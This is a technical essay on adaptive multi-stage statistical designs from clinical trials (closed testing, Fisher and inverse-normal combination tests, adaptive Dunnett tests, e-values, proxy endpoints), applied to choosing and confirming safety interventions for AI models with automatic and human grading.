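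The design starts by comparing the drug with the control in all patients, at an alpha of 0.04. If that test passes, the researchers claim a benefit for patients in general. If it fails, they divide the patients into two parts. They use one part to develop a signature, a rule that predicts from gene activity who is sensitive to the drug. They then apply the rule to the other part and compare outcomes for the sensitive patients there, at an alpha of 0.01. If the drug does nothing for anyone, the chance of a false claim is at most 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. (These are two-sided levels, so the chance of falsely claiming a benefit is about half as large.)

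The 0.01 test is valid because data from its patients was not used to develop the signature, just as fresh data was not used to choose a candidate. It also tests only one subgroup. *Drug-Diagnostics Co-Development in Oncology* contrasts this with the common practice of analyzing many subgroups without controlling the error rate.

Freidlin and colleagues simulated trials with 400 patients and 10,000 genes, ten of which predicted who would benefit. When 10% of patients were sensitive and the drug raised their response rate from 25% to 90%, an ordinary test of all patients at 0.05 detected a benefit 30% of the time, and the signature design did so 61% of the time. When the drug raised the response rate only to 70%, the ordinary test succeeded 18% of the time and the signature design 19%. When 40% of patients were sensitive and their response rate rose to 60%, the ordinary test succeeded 86%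 of the time and the signature design 84%. Splitting alpha therefore loses little power when the benefit is widespread, but it helps detect a benefit in a small subgroup only when the effect there is large.

A cross-validated version lets every patient count in the final test. It divides the patients into ten parts and classifies those in each part with a signature developed on the other nine. This raised the success rate from 61% to 91% for the largest effect, and from 19% to 45% when the response rate rose to 70%. But each patient helps to classify others, so the usual p-value is not valid. The researchers instead shuffle the treatment labels, repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of settings for the signature, and count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real one.

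By analogy, a developer could split a one-sided alpha of 0.025, using 0.020 to test whether a filter makes the model safer across all its uses and 0.005 to test whether it does so in one class of uses, such as long programming tasks. If the overall test fails, the developer could use half the tasks to find the class where the filter seems to help most, then test the filter on that class in the other half. The error guarantee still holds if the tasks are independent, but the power figures don't carry over. Patients who respond to a drug may share a biological trait, whereas the developer defines the classes of use, which may predict a filter's effect much less well.

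If the developer names the class in advance, closed testing can recover some of the power lost in the split. Suppose the p-value is 0.023 for all uses and 0.004 for programming. With a plain split, the developer can claim only the effect in programming. Closed testing checks three hypotheses: the filter has no benefit overall, it has none in programming, and both of these are true (the intersection). The programming p-value is below 0.005, which is enough to reject the intersection, and each p-value is below the full 0.025, so the developer can make both claims. Dunnett's test is not suitable for the intersection because it applies to several treatments that share one control group. *Closed Testing Principle in Adaptive Designs* (Wassmer, 2022) also rules it out for choosing subgroups but allows the other usual tests.

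A successful overall test doesn't show that the filter helps in every use. In the simulation where only 10% of patients were sensitive and their response rate rose to 90%, the overall test at 0.04 still passed 26% of the time, and researchers following the design would then conclude that the drug benefits patients in general. Similarly, a filter that works only in programming might improve the average enough to pass, even if it does nothing in chat. A developer who wants to claim an improvement in both uses has to test each one.

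### Large numbers of candidates

Closed testing with K candidates involves 2ᴷ − 1 intersections, because each candidate can be in or out of a set and the empty set doesn't count. Three candidates give 7 intersections, ten give 1,023 and twenty give 1,048,575. Holm's procedure and graphs that use Bonferroni's test need at most K comparisons.

These shortcuts rely on consonance, which means that whenever the procedure rejects an intersection, the developer can also claim that a specific candidate in it works. Simes's test doesn't always have this property. Suppose A, B and C have p-values of 0.015, 0.016 and 0.50. The test rejects the set of all three because the second-smallest p-value is below 0.0167, and it rejects the pair A, B because both p-values are below 0.025. But it can't reject the pair A, C or the pair B, C, because in each the smaller p-value is above 0.0125 and the larger is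 above 0.025. The developer can therefore claim that at least one of A and B works, but can't say which.

Statisticians differ on how much consonance matters. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't guarantee consonance and treats it as desirable but not essential. Goeman and colleagues cite a proof by Romano and others that any procedure for controlling the familywise error rate can be improved if it isn't consonant. Knowing that one of two interventions works, but not which, is usually of limited use to a developer who has to deploy a particular one, though it would support a narrower claim that the search had found something.

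Shortcuts also exist for some tests without consonance. If a test treats all candidates alike, the developer can test only the hardest set of each size for each candidate, which consists of that candidate and the worst-scoring others. With 20 candidates, this takes 20 tests per candidate instead of 524,288. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to monitor results as data arrive. Because the hardest set can change between looks, this shortcut may miss claims that the full procedure would allow, but it allows no extra claims.

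Faster calculation doesn't lower the standard of proof. Under Holm's procedure, the best of twenty candidates needs a p-value of at most 0.00125 (a z-score of about 3.02), while the best of three needs a z-score of about 2.39. The developer also has to count every candidate it could have made a claim about, including those it dropped because they scored badly. It must fix this list before seeing the scores, which is impossible if those scores will shape new candidates.

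## How can results from before and after the choice be combined?

A test on fresh data alone doesn't use candidate A's first-stage z of 2.10. A developer who commits to a combination test before the first stage can use both results. They calculate a p-value from each stage's data, then combine the two with a formula fixed in advance. Peter Bauer proposed the approach in 1989 for experiments whose design changes partway through, and Bauer and Köhne developed it further in 1994.

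Wassmer recommends combining the p-values from the two stages, because the null distribution of the combined result stays the same whatever the developer changes between the stages. Pooling the raw data and running an ordinary test would be simpler, but the distribution of the pooled result depends on how the developer made the choice and how much data they then decided to collect.

### Two formulas

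Bauer and Köhne used a rule that the statistician R. A. Fisher had published in 1932 for combining separate experiments. The developer multiplies the two p-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product is at most some cutoff c. The cutoff has to be much smaller than alpha, because the product of two numbers below 1 is often small by chance. If the candidate is useless and both p-values are exact, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given a first-stage p-value of u, the second has to be at most c/u, which has probability c/u (or 1, if u is already below c). Averaging over u gives

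P(P₁P₂ ≤ c) = c + ∫ (c/u) du = c(1 − ln c)

where the integral runs from c to 1. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives c = 0.0038. A cutoff of 0.025 for the product would let a useless candidate pass 11.7% of the time.

The inverse-normal rule converts each p-value back to a z-score and takes a weighted sum:

z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

If the candidate has no effect and the p-values are exact and independent, this sum has a standard normal distribution, so the usual cutoff of 1.96 applies. Each squared weight is typically set to that stage's planned share of the data. With two equal-sized stages, both weights are √0.5, or about 0.707.

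Either rule can allow an early claim. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, give the general condition, which for Fisher's rule becomes

α₁ + c ln(α₀/α₁) = α

Here the developer claims success immediately if the first-stage p-value is at most α₁ and gives up if it is above α₀. If the developer keeps c at 0.0038 and promises to give up whenever the first-stage p-value exceeds 0.5 (α₀), then α₁ can be 0.0102. The developer must keep this promise, because continuing after a p-value of 0.6 would push the error rate above 2.5%.

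### Combining inside every intersection

Neither formula corrects for having had three candidates. Bauer and Kieser (1999) solved this by using combination tests within closed testing, and Posch and others (2005) and Bretz and others (2006) worked out the details for trials that drop treatments. Each intersection hypothesis gets its own first-stage p-value, second-stage p-value and combination test.

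Dropped candidates have no second-stage data, but the developer still has to test the sets that include them. *Dose Selection in Seamless Phase II/III Clinical Trials* (Kimani, Stallard and Hutton, 2007) describes the solution for three treatments. If treatment 3 stops after the first stage, the second-stage test of treatments 1 and 3 becomes the test of treatment 1 alone, and the test of all three becomes the test of treatments 1 and 2. This is valid because, if no treatment in a set works, the ones that continued don't work either. Mehta and colleagues add that a set with no surviving members gets a second-stage p-value of 1. In the method Friede and colleagues use, a dropped candidate can never be claimed, which makes the test somewhat conservative.

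In the running example, only A continues, so its z of 1.90 is the second-stage value for every set that includes A. The first-stage values come from Bonferroni's test, and the two stages have equal weight.

| Set | First-stage p | First-stage z | Second-stage z | Combined z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.054 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 2.48 |
| A, B | 0.036 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.62 |
| A, C | 0.036 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.62 |
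| A | 0.018 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 2.83 |

All four combined values exceed 1.96, so the developer can claim that A works (adjusted p-value 0.0065), although neither stage alone was enough. Fisher's rule also confirms A, since the largest product is 0.0015, for the set of all three.

Only the first stage needs a correction for multiple candidates here, because only A continued. If B had also continued, with a second-stage p-value of 0.20, the sets containing both would have needed a second-stage correction. Doubling A's p-value of 0.029 gives a z of 1.58, which would lower the combined z for the set of all three from 2.48 to 2.25, and A would still pass.

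Mehta and colleagues work through a longer example with 210 patients, based on the schizophrenia trial described earlier. The analysts look at the results halfway through and allow an error rate of 0.00153 at that point, which leaves a cutoff of 0.0245 for the combined p-values at the end. In the illustrative data, the high dose has a first-stage p-value of 0.00045 on total symptoms. Every intersection containing the corresponding null hypothesis has an adjusted p-value below 0.00153, so the analysts can claim that effect at the halfway point. They can claim the high dose's effect on negative symptoms only after the second stage, when the largest combined p-value among its remaining intersections is 0.0158, below the 0.0245 cutoff.

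### How much the second stage has to show

Once the first stage is over, the developer can work out exactly what the second stage must deliver. For the inverse-normal rule, the second-stage p-value has to be at most

A(p₁) = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − w₁z₁) / w₂]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the conditional error function, the error still allowed in the second stage given what the first stage showed. For the set of all three candidates, (1.96 − 0.707 × 1.61) / 0.707 is 1.16, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.123. The other sets that include A have better first-stage results and need less, so A needs a second-stage z of at least 1.16.

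The requirement would be different if the developer had sent another candidate forward, perhaps because A was too slow to deploy.

| Candidate sent forward | Fresh data only | Inverse-normal rule | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.96 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| B | 1.96 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
| C | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.33 |

Compared with testing on fresh data alone, combining the stages makes A much easier to confirm, B slightly easier or no easier, and C harder. With equal weights, the inverse-normal rule makes confirmation easier than a test on fresh data only if the largest first-stage p-value among the sets containing the candidate is below about 0.21. A developer who expects to overrule the first-stage scores often, for reasons such as cost or speed, may do better with fresh data alone.

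Sending C forward can also let the developer reject the intersection of all three hypotheses without being able to name an intervention that works. If C then scored 2.20, the combined z would be 2.69 for the intersection but only 1.77 for C by itself. Wassmer lists this loss of consonance as a drawback of adaptive closed tests.

The conditional error also helps the developer plan the size of the second stage, which may be chosen after seeing the first-stage scores. Suppose the developer thinks A's first-stage score was partly luck, and that its true effect would produce a z of 1.5 on average in an evaluation of that size. A second stage of the same size would then confirm A 63% of the time, compared with 32% for a test on fresh data alone. A 90% chance would require a second stage 2.7 times as large as the first, or 4.7 times as large if the test used only fresh data.

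Kimani and colleagues use the same calculation to decide which doses should continue. For each possible set of doses, they predict the chance that the trial will show at least one dose to be effective, counting only doses with acceptable toxicity. Adding a dose means each dose needs stronger evidence, because the remaining error has to cover all the doses that continue. In the running example, continuing B alongside A would raise the z that A needs from 1.16 to 1.54. A developer choosing among several strengths of a filter could plan the same way, treating refusals of harmless requests as the toxicity.

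### Why the selection rule can stay open

The developer doesn't have to say in advance how they will choose. The proof extends the one for fresh data, with the conditional error A(P₁) in place of α. As in any closed test, it is enough to show that the developer rejects H_T, the intersection hypothesis for the candidates that are in fact useless, with probability at most α.

Let P₁ and P₂ be that hypothesis's p-values from the two stages. The proof needs the second-stage p-value to remain valid given everything the developer saw in the first stage:

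P(P₂ ≤ u | first-stage data) ≤ u, for every u from 0 to 1

This is the p-clud condition. The name is an abbreviation, which Brannath and Fischer spell out: conditionally on the first stage, the p-value is stochastically larger than or equal to the uniform distribution. Small values are therefore no more common than they should be. With this condition,

P(rejecting H_T) = E[P(P₂ ≤ A(P₁) | first-stage data)] ≤ E[A(P₁)] ≤ α

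The first inequality holds because A(P₁) is a fixed number once the first stage is over, so the condition applies with u = A(P₁). The second holds because the combination test sets its cutoff so that the average of A(P₁) is exactly α when P₁ is uniform. If P₁ tends to be larger than uniform, the average can only fall, because A decreases as P₁ rises.

The proof doesn't depend on the selection rule. The choice affects which candidates contribute to P₂, but their fresh data give a valid p-value whichever candidates are chosen. Friede and colleagues still advise writing down a selection rule, because without one researchers can't calculate the design's power or plan its sample size.

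The p-clud condition can fail if data that influenced the choice leak into the second stage. Cancer trials often have this problem. Some patients who enrolled before the choice are still alive when it is made, and the measurements that informed it, such as tumor growth, also predict how long they will live. If their later deaths counted as second-stage data, P₂ would no longer be independent of the choice. *Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the data by patient rather than by date. Everyone who enrolled before the cutoff for the choice stays in the first stage, whenever their outcome occurs. By the same reasoning, if a developer chooses A because of an automatic grader's scores on 500 answers, and people grade those same answers a month later, the human grades are first-stage data.

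Even with a clean division, the condition usually holds only approximately. Friede and colleagues note that in practice it is satisfied asymptotically, so the approximation improves as the samples grow. An evaluation that finds only two or three failures may be too small for the approximation to be accurate, in which case the developer should use an exact test in each stage.

### What has to be fixed in advance

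The developer has wide freedom in choosing a candidate, but not in the analysis. Before the first stage, they have to fix the list of hypotheses, alpha, the first-stage test for every intersection, the combination formula and its weights. They can choose the second stage's size and tests later, as long as they do so before any second-stage data arrive. In the schizophrenia example, Mehta and colleagues look at the first-stage results and then change how they divide alpha among the remaining hypotheses in the second stage, and the guarantee still holds.

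Choosing the weights after seeing the results makes false claims more likely. If a developer had two independent z-scores for a single useless candidate and picked the weights that gave the highest combined score, the candidate would pass about 6.2% of the time instead of 2.5%. If the developer instead ran both the combination test and the fresh-data test and used whichever gave the better result, it would make a false claim about 4% of the time.

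Fixed weights can become inefficient when the plan changes. If the developer gives the stages equal weight and then makes the second stage 2.7 times as large as the first, each second-stage answer gets less weight than each first-stage answer. The test is still valid, but changing the weights to match the new sizes would invalidate it.

### The adaptive Dunnett test

A developer can also get the conditional error from an ordinary test that ignores the possibility of changes, instead of from a combination formula. After the first stage, they calculate how likely that test would be to reject a true null hypothesis given the data so far. They can then replace the rest of the plan with any test that has the same conditional error. *Adaptive Dunnett Tests based on conditional-rejection-probabilities* (Gutjahr, 2015) explains why this works. If two tests have the same chance of rejecting given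 the interim data, whatever those data are, they have the same chance of rejecting overall.

Koenig and others applied this idea to Dunnett's test in *Adaptive Dunnett tests for treatment selection* (2008). Suppose the developer had planned to run A, B and C through both stages and use Dunnett's test on all the data. For the set of all three, the highest overall z-score would have to reach 2.35. Given first-stage scores of 2.10, 1.40 and 0.30, A would need a second-stage score of at least 1.22, B 1.92 and C 3.02. If all three are useless, the chance that at least one reaches its required score is about 0.126, allowing for the shared baseline. When the developer drops B and C, A can be tested at the full 0.126 level, which requires a second-stage z-score of 1.15.

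Without the adaptive step, the developer could still have dropped B and C and kept the original cutoff of 2.35, but A would then have needed 1.22. This is safe but needlessly strict, because the cutoff still allows for B or C passing by chance, which can't happen once they are dropped. *Adaptive Dunnett tests for treatment selection* shows that the adaptive version is uniformly better than the classical test, which is strictly conservative when treatments are dropped.

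Which method has the lower threshold depends on the first-stage scores. With Dunnett's test inside the inverse-normal rule, A would need 1.09, slightly less than with the adaptive Dunnett test. But if B had scored 2.00 in the first stage instead of 1.40, the adaptive Dunnett test would require only about 1.03 from A, because the original plan would have given B a good chance of passing too. The inverse-normal rule would still require 1.09, since Dunnett's p-value for a set depends only on its best score. In every scenario Mehta and colleagues simulated, the conditional error approach had more power than the combination approach, both to make at least one correct claim and to make all of them. They suggest that consonance may partly explain the difference.

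The adaptive Dunnett test needs more assumptions than a combination test. Gutjahr notes that it requires either a known control mean or the same allocation ratio in both stages, so a developer who ran the baseline on as many prompts as each candidate in the first stage would have to do so again in the second. The test also requires known correlations between the candidates' scores. *Adaptive graph-based multiple testing procedures* avoids the need for known correlations by calculating a partial conditional error for each candidate and adding them up. With Bonferroni's test as the original plan, the partial errors for A, B and C are about 0.099, 0.024 and 0.001. Their sum is 0.124, so A would need a second-stage z-score of 1.16. This method suits AI evaluations that run every model on the same tasks, where the correlations are unknown.

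Some real trials use simpler methods. *Phase II/III Adaptive Design with Treatment Selection* (Bretz, Lawrence and Thomas, 2007) describes a Novartis trial for a chronic disease that started with four doses and kept two. It planned for 115 patients in each of seven groups in the first stage and 285 more in each of four groups in the second. An independent committee chose the doses from two-week results, following written guidelines that it could depart from if the data were unexpected. The final analysis divided alpha by four, the original number of doses, even though it would test only two. A developer who did the same with three candidates would pool A's data from both stages and need an overall z of 2.39. A would pass, with a pooled z of about 2.83. But this method requires the developer to keep to the planned second-stage size.

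### E-values

A combination test gives one final answer. If A had scored 1.00 in the second stage instead of 1.90, it would have failed, and the developer could not have used a third evaluation to change that result. E-values, a newer way of measuring evidence, allow the developer to add a third evaluation after such a failure and combine its evidence with the first two.

An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. If each new evaluation produces an e-value that meets this condition given all the earlier ones, the developer can multiply them. When the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the running product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so with α = 0.025 the developer can claim success as soon as the product reaches 40.

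Brannath and Fischer prove that these tests and adaptive designs are formally equivalent. From a two-stage design with conditional error A, they define

E₁ = A/α and E₂ = 1/A if the second stage passes, or 0 if it fails

The product of the two e-values is 1/α when the design rejects the null hypothesis and 0 when it doesn't. In the running example, the set of all three candidates has a conditional error of 0.123, so the first e-value is 4.9. Passing the second stage multiplies it by 8.1, which gives 40. Conversely, multiplying any running product of e-values by α and capping the result at 1 gives a valid conditional error function.

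People use them differently in practice. A combination test spends all of its alpha, so its e-value ends at either 40 or 0. Most e-values change more gradually with the data. A common type is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Suppose the developer decides beforehand that a useful candidate should score a z of 2 on average. The likelihood ratio for a score of z is then exp(2z − 2). A gets 9.0 in the first stage and 6.0 in the second, B gets 2.2 in the first, and C gets 0.2.

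To test an intersection, the developer averages the first-stage e-values in the set, which is valid however they are correlated. For all three candidates the average is 3.8. Multiplying by A's second-stage e-value of 6.0 gives 23, short of the 40 required, so the same data that confirmed A under the combination test do not confirm it here. The developer can still run an unplanned third evaluation, and a z of about 1.27 would bring the product to 40. Brannath and Fischer call this optional continuation.

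E-values also give the developer some choice of alpha after seeing the result. A product of 23 would be enough at an alpha of 0.05, which requires only 20. Relaxing alpha this way voids the guarantee for p-values, but e-values keep a weaker one. If a false claim at level α counts as a loss of 1/α, the average loss is at most 1 however the developer picks alpha. A company might use this to demand stronger evidence for an intervention that turned out to have worrying side effects, as Brannath and Fischer discuss for drugs with more adverse events.

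These advantages come with a loss of power, as the example shows. Brannath and Fischer argue that a test can't fully use its alpha and also leave full room to continue. They also show that a test based on e-values can often be improved by turning it into a series of nested combination tests, if the null distributions are known. Such a series allows extra stages, but only if the developer decides on them in time. After the first stage, for instance, the developer could plan two more evaluations of A instead of one and require an equally weighted z of 1.16 from the two together, as long as they decide this before seeing any second-stage results. For a developer with a fixed budget and one planned confirmation, the combination test looks like the better choice. E-values make more sense for a team that expects to keep evaluating the same intervention and doesn't know when it will stop.

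### How much first-stage data are worth

Hampson and Jennison measured the benefit of combining stages in their simplified migraine trial. They compared several methods with the best possible rule, or an upper bound on it, for eight patterns of treatment effects. An efficiency of 90% means the best rule would need 90% as many patients for the same power. They tried a small first stage, with 28 patients per group followed by 140, and a larger one, with 56 followed by 112.

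| Method | Efficiency, small first stage | Efficiency, larger first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of both stages, with a raised cutoff | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Inverse-normal rule with Dunnett's test | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Inverse-normal rule with Simes's test | 95–99% | 91–99% |
| Fisher's rule with Dunnett's test | 95–96% | 95–97% |
| Fisher's rule with Simes's test | 93–96% | 93–97% |
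| Second-stage data only | 90–97% | 82–89% |

Combining the stages doesn't always increase power. When only one of the five doses worked and the first stage was small, three of the four combination tests had less power than a test that ignored the first stage. Only the inverse-normal rule with Dunnett's test had more. Fisher's rule gives both stages equal weight, which poorly suits a trial that collects five times as much data per group in the second stage. Hampson and Jennison recommend the first two methods in the table.

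They also calculated how many extra second-stage patients would increase power as much as using the first-stage data. For typical patterns of effects, this number was about 50% to 70% of the number of first-stage patients on the chosen treatment and the control. In one set of scenarios with a modest best effect, it ranged from 22%, when the other four doses had no effect, to almost 100%, when they were 95% as effective as the best. The percentage is low when one dose is far better than the rest because that dose would be chosen without luck, so the correction for luck is mostly unnecessary and reduces power. It is higher when the doses are nearly equal because the chosen dose probably was lucky, and its inflated first-stage result offsets the correction.

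By this measure, a developer who collects 500 answers from each model in each stage and combines them well would have about as much power as one who tests A and the baseline on 750 to 850 fresh answers each. Guo and colleagues also found a useful gain in a recent simulation of a cancer trial that started with two doses, chose one and combined the stages with the inverse-normal rule. When the doses were equally effective, their design had 83% to 92% power, 8 to 10 percentage points more than a design that discarded the first-stage data. Its familywise error rate was 2.3% to 2.4%, just under the 2.5% limit.

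Hampson and Jennison doubt that the gain always justifies the planning a seamless trial requires, though they think such a trial can be very worthwhile for rare diseases, where patients are scarce. For AI evaluations, planning is probably a smaller obstacle than getting good enough first-stage data. Those data have to measure the confirmatory outcome to count toward the final claim. If people must therefore review long evaluations of every candidate, including the ones the developer will soon drop, it may be cheaper to screen with a proxy and spend the savings on a larger final test.

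## What can an early proxy measurement contribute?

Suppose the first stage measures only a proxy, such as an automatic grader's scores, while the final claim is based on human grades. The developer can use the proxy freely to choose a candidate, but can't validly count a good proxy score as evidence for the final claim.

A p-value for improvement on the proxy tests a different null hypothesis, that the candidate doesn't improve the proxy. A candidate can improve the grader's scores without making the model any safer, perhaps by adding warnings that the grader rewards. Suppose such a candidate has an average z of 3 on the proxy, and the developer combines this z with the second-stage z for the confirmatory outcome, weighting them equally. The candidate would pass 56% of the time instead of 2.5%. With four times as much proxy data, its average z would double to 6, and it would pass 99% of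 the time.

In the running example, the first stage measured the confirmatory outcome. If the scores of 2.10, 1.40 and 0.30 had come from an automatic grader, the developer could still have used them to choose A. But A's z of 1.90 on fresh data would then be the only evidence for the final claim, and A would fail because 1.90 is below the required 1.96. When both stages measured the confirmatory outcome, A passed with a combined z of 2.48.

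### Scoring the first-stage units later

The developer can still use the first stage as evidence by going back and measuring the confirmatory outcome on it. Tim Friede and others proposed this for clinical trials in 2011, and Kunz, Friede and colleagues (2015), in *A comparison of methods for treatment selection*, set out the method in formulas. As in the cancer trial design described earlier, each patient stays in the stage in which they enrolled. The researchers choose a treatment from early readings on N₁ patients per group, then wait for those patients' final outcomes. For treatment i, the first-stage score is

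Zᵢ,₁ = √(N₁/2) × (Ȳᵢ − Ȳ₀) / σ

where Ȳᵢ and Ȳ₀ are the average final outcomes of the first-stage patients on the treatment and the control, and σ is the standard deviation between patients. The second-stage score has the same form but uses only patients who enrolled after the choice. The researchers correct the first-stage p-values for the number of treatments and combine the stages within a closed test, as before. The early readings affect only the choice.

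For AI evaluations, the unit is a task together with the models' answers to it. Suppose every model answers 500 tasks, an automatic grader scores the answers, and the developer picks A. A and the baseline then answer 500 new tasks, and people grade their answers to both sets. The human grades on the original tasks give the first-stage p-value, and those on the new tasks give the second. If A has a z-score of 1.90 on the new tasks, it needs at least 1.52 on the original ones to pass with Bonferroni's correction. The developer must commit to this analysis before seeing any human grades.

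The correction is necessary even though the developer chose without seeing the human grades. Answers that score well with the grader by luck will often also score well with people, so choosing by proxy score partly selects for luck in the confirmatory outcome. If luck on the two measures is only weakly related, the correction is stricter than necessary.

People don't have to grade the answers from B and C. The software that Friede and colleagues describe lets researchers stop following patients on dropped treatments and sets the missing scores to minus infinity. The correction still counts all the original treatments, so the test remains valid. It loses power only when a dropped treatment would have had a better final score than the chosen one.

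This method may be less useful for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. Following an enrolled patient is usually cheaper than recruiting another, but a model can often produce new answers for much less than it costs to have people grade them. If human grading is the main expense, the developer should have people grade fresh answers, which need no correction for the choice of intervention. Grading the original answers makes more sense when running the tasks is expensive, as with programming tasks that take an agent many hours.

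### Outcomes that are still pending

Dividing the data by date instead of by unit can make false claims more likely. *Designing an Adaptive Trial with Treatment Selection and a Survival Endpoint* (Jennison, Jenkins and Stone, 2016) describes a cancer trial that compares intensive and slower dosing with a control. Investigators choose between the two schedules partly on progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies, but the final claim is about overall survival.

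Dividing the deaths by date would work if no choice were based on other information, because the change in the standard survival statistic after the interim analysis is independent of its earlier value. Making a choice based on progression breaks that independence, and Jennison and colleagues consider it almost certain that the error rate would rise.

The same leak could occur when a developer chooses A because its unfinished agent tasks look promising after an hour, then counts the final results of those tasks in the second stage. Suppose A, B and C are all useless, and the automatic grader's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human grades of the same answers. The developer picks the candidate with the best grader score, has people grade those same answers, and tests the result at 0.025 as if the data were fresh. The chance of a false claim is then about 5.2%. It would be 2.5% with no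 correlation and 6.3% with a perfect correlation, the same as testing all three candidates without correction.

*An adaptive seamless phase II/III design for oncology trials with subpopulation selection* (Jenkins, Stone and Jennison, 2011) solved this problem for trials that choose between a subgroup and the full population. Its method keeps the error rate below 2.5% even when the early and final survival outcomes differ but are correlated. Like the Friede method, it divides the data by enrollment.

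The researchers also have to fix the length of follow-up for the first group in advance. Otherwise they could see that its patients on the new treatment were doing well, follow them for longer and recruit fewer new patients. For the same reason, a developer should decide beforehand which first-stage answers people will grade. Having people grade only the answers that the automatic grader scored highly would bias the result.

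The researchers make the choice before the first-stage p-values exist, so they can't use those p-values to claim success early. Jennison and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation, because few patients have died by then.

### What a misleading proxy costs

If the developer keeps the stages separate, a bad proxy can't push the rate of false claims above alpha, because the earlier proofs hold for any selection rule, even one based on a proxy that favors worse candidates. A bad proxy does reduce power, since it makes the developer more likely to take the wrong candidate forward.

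Jennison and colleagues measured this loss in simulations of their cancer trial. Control patients died at 1.35 times the rate of patients on the better schedule and 1.11 times the rate of those on the other. There were 300 deaths among each stage's patients. Power here means the chance of choosing the better schedule and then confirming that it works.

| Effect on the proxy relative to the effect on survival | Proxy events before the choice | Power |
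|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 360 | 88% |
| Equal | 300 | 82% |
| 0.9 times | 270 | 78% |
| 0.8 times | 240 | 74% |
| 0.7 times | 210 | 68% |

A trial of the same size that kept both schedules to the end had 78% power, so choosing early was worthwhile only when the proxy was informative enough. Under the same normal approximation, the early choice would be the better schedule about 92% of the time in the second row of the table, but only 80% in the last row.

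A proxy can also fail to distinguish a good candidate from a mediocre one. Chataway, Nicholas and colleagues (2011), in *A novel adaptive design strategy increases the efficiency of clinical trials*, simulated this for progressive multiple sclerosis with three treatments and 1,200 patients, using brain scans after one year to choose treatments and disability after three years to judge them. When only one treatment worked, taking forward only the treatment with the best scan results gave at least 80% power for an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. When two treatments had equally good scan results but one had a smaller effect on disability, that rule did much worse. A flexible rule that could keep treatments with similar scan results still had about 80% power. A developer whose proxy gives two candidates nearly the same score therefore has a reason to take both forward, if the budget allows.

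### Two kinds of correlation

A developer might check an automatic grader by having people grade some of the same answers. If the two sets of grades agree closely on one model's answers, that doesn't show that the grader's scores can be used to choose between interventions. In the made-up example below, higher scores mean safer answers, and candidate interventions P, Q and R add different numbers of warnings.

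| Model | Grader's scores on three answers | People's scores on the same answers | Change in grader's average | Change in people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | – | – |
| P | 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6 | +3 | −1 |
| Q | 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 7 | +2 | 0 |
| R | 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | +1 | +1 |

The grader and the people rank each model's answers identically, with a correlation of 1. Across the three candidates, however, the correlation between the effect on the grader's scores and the effect on people's scores is −1. The grader gives a model's safer answers higher scores, but it also gives higher scores for warnings, and the candidates differ most in their warnings. A developer who chose by the grader's scores would pick P, the only candidate that makes the model worse.

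In *Data-driven treatment selection for seamless phase II/III trials incorporating early-outcome data*, Kunz, Friede and colleagues (2014) call these two properties individual-level and group-level surrogacy. A proxy can have group-level surrogacy without much individual-level surrogacy. In the multiple sclerosis data, changes on the scans at one year had a correlation of only 0.13 with changes in disability at three years. Chataway and colleagues still proposed using the scans because, they argued, the early measure only has to indicate whether a treatment's mechanism is working, not predict how each patient will fare.

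The correlation of effects matters more when the developer chooses on the proxy alone, but it is much harder to estimate. Thousands of graded answers from one model provide no information about it. The developer needs both measurements for more than a few interventions. If five interventions gave an observed correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.28 to 0.99, even if the developer had measured every effect without error. The correlation across past interventions may also not hold for a new kind of intervention, since a training method that improves results on one test may not improve them on another.

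### Adding a few confirmatory outcomes

Instead of relying on the proxy alone, the developer can measure the confirmatory outcome on a small part of the first stage and use both to choose. A method that Stallard proposed in 2010 does this for trials. It estimates each treatment's final effect from the n₁ patients whose final outcomes are available, then improves the estimate using the early readings from all N₁ patients. Kunz and colleagues give the effective number of final outcomes as

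N* = n₁ / [1 − ρ²(1 − n₁/N₁)]

where ρ is the correlation within each group between the early and final outcomes. If an automatic grader scores 500 answers from each model and people grade 25 of them, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 25 human grades worth about 33. A correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 108. The estimate doesn't assume that an effect on the proxy carries over to the final outcome, so in principle this method could detect that P was making the model worse.

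Kunz and colleagues compared it with choosing on the early outcome alone, in simulations with three treatments, 100 early readings per group and only five final outcomes. When the treatments' effects on the two outcomes had a correlation of 1, choosing on the early outcome alone identified the best treatment at least as often. At 0.95, it did better only if the correlation within groups was small. At 0.9, it always did worse, and as the correlation between effects approached −1, it almost never identified the best treatment.

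These thresholds would not apply to most AI evaluations, because the simulated treatments differed from one another as much as individual patients did. With differences that large, five final outcomes are already quite informative. A simple formula shows how the threshold changes. If the candidates' true effects vary with standard deviation t, and individual scores vary with standard deviation s, the correlation between a candidate's first-stage average and its true effect on the confirmatory outcome is

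r = ρ_E / √(1 + s²/(N t²))

Here ρ_E is the correlation between effects on the two outcomes and N is the number of scores. For Stallard's method, ρ_E is 1 and N is N*. If effects and errors are normally distributed and t/s is the same for both outcomes, the method with the higher r finds the best candidate more often. In the simulated trials, if there is no correlation within groups, the proxy alone has the higher r when ρ_E exceeds about 0.92, which agrees with the simulation results.

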